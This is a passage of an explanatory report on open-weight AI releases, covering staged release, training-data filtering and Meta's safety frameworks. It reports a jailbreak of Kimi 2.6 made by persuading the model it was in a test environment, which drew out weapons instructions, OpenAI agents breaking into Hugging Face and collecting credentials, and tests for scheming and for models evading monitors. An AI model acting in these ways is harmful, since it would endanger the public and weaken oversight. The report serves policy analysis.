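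The argument also relies on developers keeping their word. OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy in August 2026 while it was still deciding what to do about Astra. It had a reasonable excuse, since most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can revise it when a model gets close to it. Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

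Broken promises would matter less at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google than at Meta or DeepSeek, because the first three could abandon every threshold in their policies and still keep their weights private to protect their sales. If a company gains from publishing its weights, only its own policy or the law can stop it.

Withholding weights also does little good if someone steals them. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect the model's weights. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

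### What would count against it

The clearest evidence against the view would be a developer publishing a model's weights after finding that the model exceeded the developer's own danger threshold. DeepSeek could be a good test because it benefits from publishing and has now put in writing when it will withhold weights. Its withholding a model that matched the frontier in hacking would support the argument much more than another closed release from Anthropic. The argument would look considerably weaker if DeepSeek published such a model with a thin safety margin.

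The danger might also turn out to be smaller than developers think. If open-weight models lag in hacking ability by as much as Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, they would have abilities like those of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. If such models circulated for a year or two without a serious attack, developers would have good reason to raise their thresholds, and Alexander's ban would become less likely.

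A growing gap between open and closed models would be weaker evidence that developers care about thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. The world's best model would then stay closed even if no developer cared about thresholds, because the companies willing to publish such a model could not build one.

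## The view that capable weights will and should be published

Supporters of open weights accept that a developer cannot take a published model back, but they think withholding the weights is the greater danger. They argue that open weights let more people find a model's faults, give defenders tools as good as the attackers', let users own the technology they depend on, and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Most of them say that developers should publish capable models, but far fewer predict that the leading developers will publish their best ones.

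The fullest recent statements of this view appeared in the summer of 2026. One is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Anthropic declined to sign in July. The other is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August.

### Finding faults

The letter's signatories compare models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Programmers who can read a program's code find mistakes that its authors missed, and the signatories expect people who have a model's weights to find its flaws in the same way. They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

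Some research requires a model's weights. A researcher who has them can trace the arithmetic behind an answer, or retrain the model to find out what an attacker could make it do. A chat service shows only the model's answers, so if the weights are withheld, only the developer and the people it invites can run such tests.

The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a mistake in the Linux kernel can usually point to the lines that cause it, and users then install a corrected version. Weights contain no such lines, and someone who wants to exploit a flawed model will keep the flawed copy. The developer may also not respond to reports of a flaw. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting round the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, mainly by convincing the model that it was inside a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making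 instructions and recipes for nerve agents. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot and got no reply.

Mindgard did this through the model's instructions, without altering the weights. Outsiders can find such flaws in closed models too, where the host can fix them. The argument from inspection applies better to research into how models work in general, much of which can use a model some way behind the frontier. A dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models would be an exception, because outsiders cannot study it until someone gives them access.

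### Defending against attackers

Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that was skilled at hacking, computer systems would become more secure than they are today, because their owners would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. If only one person had one, he writes, that person could break into almost any system. He also expects the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same model.

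Supporters of open weights can cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attackers got in through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what had happened, the company's staff used language models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the requests contained real attack commands and the providers' guardrails blocked them. Hugging Face's explanation is that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

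The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says that using AI this way cut the work from the usual days to hours. Because the model ran in-house, the credentials in the log never left the company.

This is good evidence that a defender may need a model that will not refuse. It is weaker evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to the attackers'. The attacking agents ran on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. GLM-5.2 was almost certainly weaker than these but was still good enough to analyze the log, probably because reading a log after a break-in is easier than breaking in. Zuckerberg cites the case as an example of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face describes using the model to analyze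 the log.

Closed developers can meet part of the need by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for selected customers. But a company that has not signed up before an attack would struggle to do so during one, and it would still have to send its credentials to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

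Attackers can also act faster than defenders who have the same model. Suppose a new open-weight model lets anyone find a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. The software's maker, using the same model, finds the flaw on the same day and issues a fix within a week. If a tenth of the hospitals take more than a month to install it, attackers still have 100 targets at the end of that month. Zuckerberg allows for this problem by proposing that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public gets access. Defenders would have little use for this head start if giving everyone the model at once were enough to protect them. He does say that the gain in security will come over time.

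His argument about biological weapons hardly relies on equal access. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments than restrict knowledge, but he would change course if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for cases is a reasonable policy if the first one is small, as Alexander expects, but a bad one if it is a pandemic. To show how slow the defence would be even at best, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid vaccines in record time.

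The argument for giving defenders access is therefore fairly strong for hacking but weak for biology. Even a developer that fully accepted it would have a reason to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publishing it.

### Owning the model

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it regardless of what its developer or a government later decides. Anthropic's customers did not have this option in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. In the letter, published the next month, the signatories wrote that organisations want to know they will not become "locked into a single provider". Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if the economy comes to depend on AI, open weights could be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Even Amodei agrees that open weights give customers greater control.

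How much control published weights give a customer depends on whether the customer can run the model. The best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are far too large for an ordinary computer, so most businesses will rent machines from a hosting company. They will still be freer than Anthropic's customers were, because several hosts can offer the same weights and a customer can switch between them. In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be useful after an attack for people without an expensive server. The answer matters a good deal for the ownership argument, since small models are the only ones most people can run on hardware they own.

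There are other ways to protect users, though Alexander thinks they are fewer and harder. Zuckerberg promises one of them, a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a person tells its AI. That would protect the person's secrets but would not stop Meta from changing or withdrawing the model.

Most users can also have the benefits of ownership even if nobody publishes the best model. The signatories recommend cheap, specialised models for everyday work, and would keep "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A hospital that sorts its letters with an open-weight model is protected against a supplier's change of mind even if a much better closed model exists. Only users whose work needs the best model lose out, such as a laboratory whose research is at the limit of what any AI can do.

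### Spreading power

Zuckerberg argues mainly from the balance of power. He imagines a court case in which only one side has a superintelligent lawyer, and that side wins even when it is in the wrong. If both sides have one, he thinks, the courts become fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to companies and governments, and concludes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". The letter's signatories argue, more practically, that an economy that relies on a few closed models has single points of failure.

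Publishing weights spreads the use of a model much further than the ability to build the next one. Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms anyone could copy, so everyone who had a model could become a frontier developer. But progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and people who hold an open-weight model today "can use it but not improve upon it". Alexander finds this reassuring, but it is a disappointment for anyone who hopes that open weights will break up the power of the largest companies, because those companies would still own the data centres.

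Zuckerberg writes that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading developers training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". This describes a model that a company uses internally and offers to nobody else, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The warning doesn't cover a company that sells access to its best model but keeps the weights private, as Meta does with Muse Wonder.

### What the signatories and Zuckerberg have promised

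The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, according to the copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and IBM. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's site had more than 270 names, with Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the additions, and Microsoft has since closed it. The signatories ask American policymakers for four things:

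- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- public investment in shared datasets and testing tools
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models that leave ordinary distillation alone

Every request is addressed to the government, and no signatory undertakes to publish any weights.

A company's signature on the letter is weak evidence of whether it publishes the weights of its own best model. Four of the six developers that withhold those weights backed the letter: OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (through its parent company, SpaceX). Only two of the six that publish theirs, Mistral and Nvidia, signed it. The other four are Chinese and had no obvious reason to sign a letter about American leadership. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed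 models and frontier open models", a view a company can hold while leaving others to publish the open ones.

In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says he thinks the letter was meant to prevent a US government ban or limit on open-weight models. He calls this a reasonable concern after what happened to Fable 5. If he is right, the letter may help keep Meta free to publish its weights, but it gives Meta no new reason to do so.

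Zuckerberg has promised more than the other signatories, though less than he once did. In July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1, he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) quotes this line and another welcoming steps towards open source becoming the industry standard. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In August 2026 he wrote only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

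His main reason barely changed over those two years. The 2024 essay, quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, already warned against power "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He then wanted open source to spread the benefits of AI and keep power dispersed, but by 2026 he planned to do this mainly through Meta's own products, with free services for billions of people, personal AI agents and enough data centres to run them. Open source became a useful addition. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* dates the shift to the year or so before the 2026 essay, when Meta hired a new research team and began to favour models that it could keep proprietary and charge for.

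The 2026 essay also contains a reason to withhold weights. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A company that believes this will not want to publish its best model as soon as it is ready. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, when it already had stronger models.

### Whether pressure has changed a release decision

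Advocates could still get weights published without convincing executives that their arguments are right, if withholding did a developer enough harm. AI research developed in universities, where people build careers on work that others can check and extend, and many researchers kept that expectation when they moved to companies. A developer that publishes weights may find it easier to hire them. It also wins attention on Hugging Face, where users download, alter and compare new models within days. University researchers who study the inside of models depend on published weights and have a strong reason to ask for more. The letter's signatories cite benefits to universities, although no university signed it. A developer that stops publishing may lose the goodwill of all these people.

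All of this is plausible, but supporters of open weights often assert it without documenting it. Companies seldom say they released weights because their staff demanded it, so the evidence has to come from a few public episodes.

OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss models is probably the best of these. On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would release weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025). OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August.

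Altman's phrase is a moral one, which suggests that criticism had affected him. People in the industry gave Fortune (2025) more commercial reasons for the change: DeepSeek's success, customers who wanted models they could adapt, and a shrinking lead that made complete secrecy harder to justify. These explanations could both be true, since DeepSeek embarrassed OpenAI as well as competing with it. But people had criticized OpenAI's secrecy for years, and the company changed course within months of a strong open-weight rival appearing, so competition seems the likelier trigger. OpenAI still kept GPT-5's weights private when it launched that model in the same month.

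Meta had been the best-known American publisher of weights, but it disappointed many developers in April 2026 by launching Muse Spark as a closed model. By August it was publishing weights again. Backlash probably doesn't explain the return. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Axios had already reported in April that Meta planned to resume open releases, which left little time for a backlash to change anyone's mind. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It could also use open weights to set itself apart from those companies and to ask for political support. In this account, Meta's reputation mattered mostly with investors and politicians.

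GPT-2 is the only case in which a leading American developer published its best model after researchers had criticised it for withholding the weights. Many researchers complained in 2019 that OpenAI was breaking with scientific practice and exaggerating the danger. By the time OpenAI published the weights, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and outsiders had released their own copy, so the criticism may have had little to do with the decision. OpenAI also had no paying GPT-2 customers to lose by publishing.

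The July letter put a different kind of pressure on closed developers. Google and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models, signed over the weekend after it appeared. Forlini's Fortune newsletter, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), soon asked whether the support was genuine. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Chipmakers, for example, gain from every additional model that people run. Google and OpenAI gave up very little by signing, because the letter did not call for them to change what they published.

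Anthropic was the only frontier developer in the United States that withheld all its weights, and it came under attack for this. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in August that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic continued to withhold them, and Axios reported at the time that business customers were still paying premium prices for its models. If a bad reputation among developers were enough to force a release, it would probably have forced one from Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

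Staff might have more influence than outsiders, since a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI's staff were divided over open weights in early 2025, but not how many were on each side. The largest collective action by AI researchers in the summer of 2026 was a petition with a different aim, *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier companies published on 28 July, four days after the letter appeared. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A person could sign it and still favour open weights, but people who worry that AI is moving too fast to control seem unlikely to press their employers to publish the most capable models.

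## The view that weights will be published late and in stages

Some people think a developer should withhold the weights of its best model at first, then publish them once defences have caught up or a rival has published something as strong. In a milder version, the developer keeps its best model private and publishes a weaker model from the same family. On this view, the strongest model in the world will usually be closed, but its weights could be public a year later.

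This is usually called staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, from vetted users to a hosted service to published weights. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions. Developers now usually use the term for giving more and more people access to the same model, and they may publish the weights at the end or not at all. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model with fewer guardrails, only to vetted security vendors and researchers. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also expanding its programme for verified security users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A company can take these early steps without intending to publish the weights, so they are weak evidence that it will.

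### Thinking Machines' two questions

The main text for this view is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the American start-up Thinking Machines published on 31 July 2026. It had released the weights of its first model, Inkling, about two weeks earlier and those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, the day before.

Thinking Machines favors open weights for much the same reasons as the signatories of the July letter. It adds that every model reflects the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that publishing the weights lets others inspect and revise those choices. But it takes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a warning. It doubts that society will be safer when anyone can download superhuman hacking skills, and says it does not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It concludes that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

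The company would decide each release by asking two questions:

- **Is the model safe?** Testers find out which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get at those abilities, and what happens when someone removes the guardrails.
- **Is the ecosystem ready?** Here the company looks at the world the model will enter. Organisations should be able to patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers should have built tools that use AI to strengthen defences on a large scale.

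A late release is possible because society can become more ready for a model after it is built. A model that can find flaws in a popular web browser is dangerous while those flaws are unpatched, but becomes much less dangerous once most people have installed the fix. Thinking Machines writes that a model it holds back today "can become less risky as the ecosystem changes".

Defenders learn to cope with a capable model partly by using it, but anyone who gets access might misuse it. Thinking Machines therefore proposes intermediate steps, such as access through an API that the company monitors, hosted fine-tuning, and access for vetted defenders. With hosted fine-tuning, customers adapt the model to their needs by training it further on the company's machines, without receiving the weights. At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Thinking Machines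 also wants the steps to follow one another quickly, since lessons about an old model may not help against a new one.

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so it loses little by pausing at that step. This makes its policy easier to keep but a less certain guide to what other companies would do.

### How the company tested Inkling

Before Thinking Machines published the weights of both Inkling models, its own staff checked what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The staff also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content, tasks that involved using tools, and pairs of harmful and innocent-looking prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

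Four outside organisations also got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ordinary misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model responds to vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise tests.

In the last part, a fine-tuning study, the company trained the models further to see how dangerous they could become. OpenAI had done the same with gpt-oss, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions tests on versions of Inkling in which the company had suppressed the tendency to refuse requests. These are the most relevant tests for an open-weight model.

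Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. This is plausible, because anyone who wanted an open model for hacking probably already had a better one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, the model card reports 54.3% for Inkling, compared with 62.1% for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. The card is less useful for checking the conclusion about weapons and hacking, because its published safety scores measure whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers innocent ones, and fine-tuning can remove refusals.

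The result is weak evidence of how the company would treat a frontier model. Thinking Machines explains that it mainly compared the Inkling models with other open-weight models because neither was at the frontier. If a future Inkling model were better at hacking than every downloadable model, the same comparison would show that publishing it added risk. The company would then have to decide how much added risk to accept and whether defences were ready, which mattered far less for a model that trailed GLM-5.2.

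Comparing each release with models that are already open can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Open models are used to build later ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Who decides that defences are ready

Under Thinking Machines' approach, the company that wants to publish a model also judges whether the world is ready for it. Outside testers can check the company's claims about the model, but readiness is harder to test. It depends on how fast hospitals install patches and how carefully firms that make DNA to order screen their customers, and no single organisation can measure all of this. A developer could therefore justify whichever decision it preferred, to publish or to withhold, by choosing which defences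 to cite.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to leaving the decision to developers at all. They consider OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss sensible, but note that the company compared its model with "a moving target" under its own rules and without outside oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. DeepSeek has since adopted a policy that includes a rule on staged release.

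The three work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which proposes shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. CFG wants government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and document how to test for them. It suggests building on the UK AI Security Institute's "safety cases", in which a developer makes a precise claim that a system is safe and supports it with evidence and argument. Formal international standards would be better in principle, but CFG thinks the bodies that write them are too slow. It also admits that the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, seems more interested in particular applications of AI than in frontier models.

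Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes. This would add a step between a hosted service and full publication. The restriction would probably be hard to maintain, because Meta tried something similar with the first Llama model and the weights leaked.

Defenders may also have little time. If the industry forecast that Scott Alexander reported in August 2026 is right, they would need defences against hacking with open-weight models by about August 2027, whatever any one cautious developer does. In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei doubted that broad access favours defenders. That doubt is a much stronger argument against the last step, publication, than against giving vetted defenders a head start.

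### Trading antitrust protection for scheduled releases

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a way to make later releases more dependable. It complains that American companies publish weights voluntarily and one release at a time, so nobody can plan around the next one. The leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The same companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats, such as model theft, without being accused of colluding.

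The institute would grant the protection to companies that committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This addresses two weaknesses of Thinking Machines' approach, because someone other than the developer would judge the model's risk and the developer would lose something by breaking its promise. It leaves open how an evaluator should judge whether the rest of the world is ready.

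The institute says each release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. It thinks such releases are possible but that the range is narrow, which its own evidence supports. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. With that gap, if an American closed model reaches some level of hacking skill in January, Chinese open models would match it between May and August. If the American company publishes its weights in March, it beats the Chinese models, but defenders have had only two months to prepare. If it waits until September, publication adds little danger but gives programmers little reason to switch from a Chinese model they already use. A release could still be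 attractive for its price or its other abilities, so the conflict between safety and competitiveness is sharpest for models whose main strength is programming.

A company could also decline the trade. Those that earn the most from closed models have the most to lose by publishing, and in return they would get only permission to cooperate, which may not be worth much to a company confident in its security. Companies that accept would probably publish weaker versions of their best models. That would help the Manhattan Institute's aim of competing with China, but the companies would still withhold their strongest weights.

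### Whether the later release happens

Developers have a good record of keeping short-term promises to release weights. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines said it would release Inkling-Small's weights after testing, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 30 July. That autumn, Mistral and Moonshot also released weights within a day of the dates they had promised.

The company's next model followed its staged approach more closely. On 5 November Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights, so customers could fine-tune the model but could not yet download the results. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. It is unclear whether the company kept to that date. The model scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, 15 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone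 could already download.

All these delays lasted days or weeks, and the two at Thinking Machines gave testers time to finish. None was meant to give the world's defences time to improve. GPT-2 is the closest example of such a delay, because OpenAI watched for misuse for nine months before it published the full model.

Older closed models are stronger evidence about late release, and they count against it. OpenAI still withholds the weights of GPT-3, a 2020 model that many free models now surpass, and Anthropic has never published those of its first Claude model. Publishing either would add almost no risk today, so danger cannot be the reason. If readiness were the only obstacle, both models' weights would have been public for years. Meta and xAI have published models after building better ones, and OpenAI and Google publish models weaker than their best, so the view fits these developers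 in some form, but it does not fit Anthropic at all.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer might not need to wait for defences if it could publish a model that never learned anything very dangerous. Refusal training does not produce such a model. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 paper on the filtering experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford, explains that "[t]he unsafe knowledge remains in the model's weights" (quoted in The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*).

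Those researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. They then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted these attacks, whereas refusal training fails far easier tests. Their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. Anthropic reported a more modest result the same year. Its filtering lowered a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge about a third of the way to what it would get by guessing.

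Neither result shows that filtering would make a frontier model safe to publish. Inkling has about 140 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may be better at inferring what the filter removed. Filtering also does not stop a user from supplying the missing information. Thinking Machines treats filtering as an open research question.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer cannot apply it to a finished model that it has been withholding. It would have to train a second model on filtered data and publish that one instead. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, would avoid the expense of retraining, but Özcan and colleagues note that critics find such methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to bypass.

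Filtering, like modular training, is much better suited to limiting biological risks than hacking risks. Thinking Machines hopes to reduce "dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge". Making a virus fits that description well, because much of the work depends on facts and methods found in a fairly small body of writing. Hacking depends more on general skill with software. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A model that learns to work out why a program fails is also learning much of what it needs to find and exploit a flaw. To limit the hacking risk from publishing a strong coding model, a developer therefore still has to rely on defenders patching their systems first.

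## Meta's written conditions and how it has applied them

Meta has written release conditions, and in 2026 it published the weights of some models and withheld those of others, so its record helps show whether such conditions determine what a company does. Under these conditions, Meta had sufficient reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The conditions are a weaker explanation for why Meta published the weights of a later version in October.

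### The framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) set out its first conditions in the Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025 in line with safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework works backwards from six catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, three involving hacking or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. In one, people with low or moderate skill become able to make known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. In another, a model carries out every step of a break-in to a large, well-protected company network without human help.

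For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward the disaster. One scenario for the weapons outcome is that a small group with little skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta reasons that if a model cannot enable attackers to complete that step, they cannot use it to reach the outcome. Meta's testers therefore look for the abilities the scenario requires, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, and investigate further if the model seems to have them all.

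Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels:

- **Critical (stop development).** The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model.
- **High (do not release).** The model gives significant uplift, meaning help beyond what people could get without it, but not enough for anyone to carry out a whole scenario.
- **Moderate (release).** The model gives no significant uplift.

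Meta's procedure is less firm than its risk labels suggest. At the high level, Meta would add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate, and could presumably then release the model. At the critical level, it would pause development and look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that obstacle to the framework as a new threat scenario and rate the model again, which could lower the rating to high. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of testing was too immature. Senior managers would judge whether uplift was significant.

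### "Uniquely enable" and "net new"

A model's rating under the 2025 rules depends heavily on what Meta compares it with. A model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Each outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools and resources. Meta did not say whether existing tools include other companies' AI models, but it defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models".

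Suppose that 100 untrained groups attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. One would succeed without AI, 20 with a rival's open-weight model, and 22 with Meta's new model. Meta's model does not uniquely enable the scenario, since 20 groups would have succeeded without it. It adds only two successes to what existing tools allow, so managers might not call its contribution significant, and they could rate the model moderate and publish its weights. Meta also said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so managers could even drop this outcome from the framework as no longer net new.

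This writes the idea of marginal risk into company policy, and it can likewise miss risk that builds up over many releases. Meta defended it by saying it wanted to judge whether a model would actually enable harm, without "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". That is a good reason to release a model that merely knows a lot of chemistry, but not to ignore an increase from one successful group without AI to 22 with it.

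The wording also leaves a gap. A model that enables a scenario is not critical if another model enables it too, because a critical model must be the only one that does. Read literally, the wording does not make it high-risk either, because a high-risk model does not enable any scenario.

The phrase "uniquely enable" mattered less to decisions about weights than its prominence in Meta's framework suggests, because it determined when Meta would stop developing a model. The threshold for withholding release was one risk level lower and was based on significant uplift. Whether a model met that threshold could depend mostly on what it was compared with, even without the word "uniquely".

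Meta never applied these rules to a model at the frontier. Llama 4, whose weights it published two months after the framework appeared, was well behind the leading models. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* gives the larger released version, Maverick, 18 points on the Intelligence Index, compared with 52 for Muse Spark a year later. The framework's glossary limits its scope to models that exceed the most advanced ones, although its introduction also includes models that match them.

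### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. The new framework includes a log of the main changes, and the table compares the two versions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the high level | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
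| Test for the critical level | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Action at high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Action at critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Baseline for "net new" | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
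| Dangers | Hacking and fraud, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | One of five kinds of deployment, with no promise |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is true of the tests for danger. A model only has to be a material factor in an outcome to count as contributing substantially. In the example of the 100 groups, the baseline for a net-new harm is now the one group that would succeed without AI, so Meta can no longer dismiss the danger by pointing to the rival's model. But Meta still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have existing AI models, as it did before. Two testers could therefore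 rate the same model differently, depending on which definition they used.

The new rules also cover more models. They apply to any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to any model that is probably more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. They also apply to any model as capable as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Muse Spark was fourth on the Intelligence Index at its launch, so it might not have counted as a frontier model under the 2025 glossary.

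Meta loosened its rules for high-risk models less than the new labels suggest, since the old framework already let it use safeguards to reduce a model's risk to moderate. It changed its rules for critical-risk models more. Meta previously had to start by halting development, but it can now continue if it judges the catastrophic risks to be within acceptable levels.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. Meta tests for two ways this could begin. Its safety tests could stop predicting how a model behaves in use, or the model could evade or disable the systems that monitor it. Meta thinks the likelihood of these failures is about the same for every kind of deployment, including use inside the company, so adding loss of control to its framework gives it little extra reason to withhold weights in particular. By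 contrast, Meta expects harms from hacking and weapons to come mainly from outsiders who misuse a model it has released.

In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The 2026 version contains no such commitment, though it still counts published weights as a benefit for transparency when a release is consistent with the framework. Zuckerberg promised in an August essay to resume some open releases, but the framework does not require Meta to do so.

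### What an open release has to pass

Meta applies the same three levels to every kind of deployment and has no separate threshold for publishing weights, but it tests a model for open release against a stronger attacker. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can prompt it and try to get around its refusals. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Meta says it will train such a model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most anyone could get out of it. It may also test a version that never refuses.

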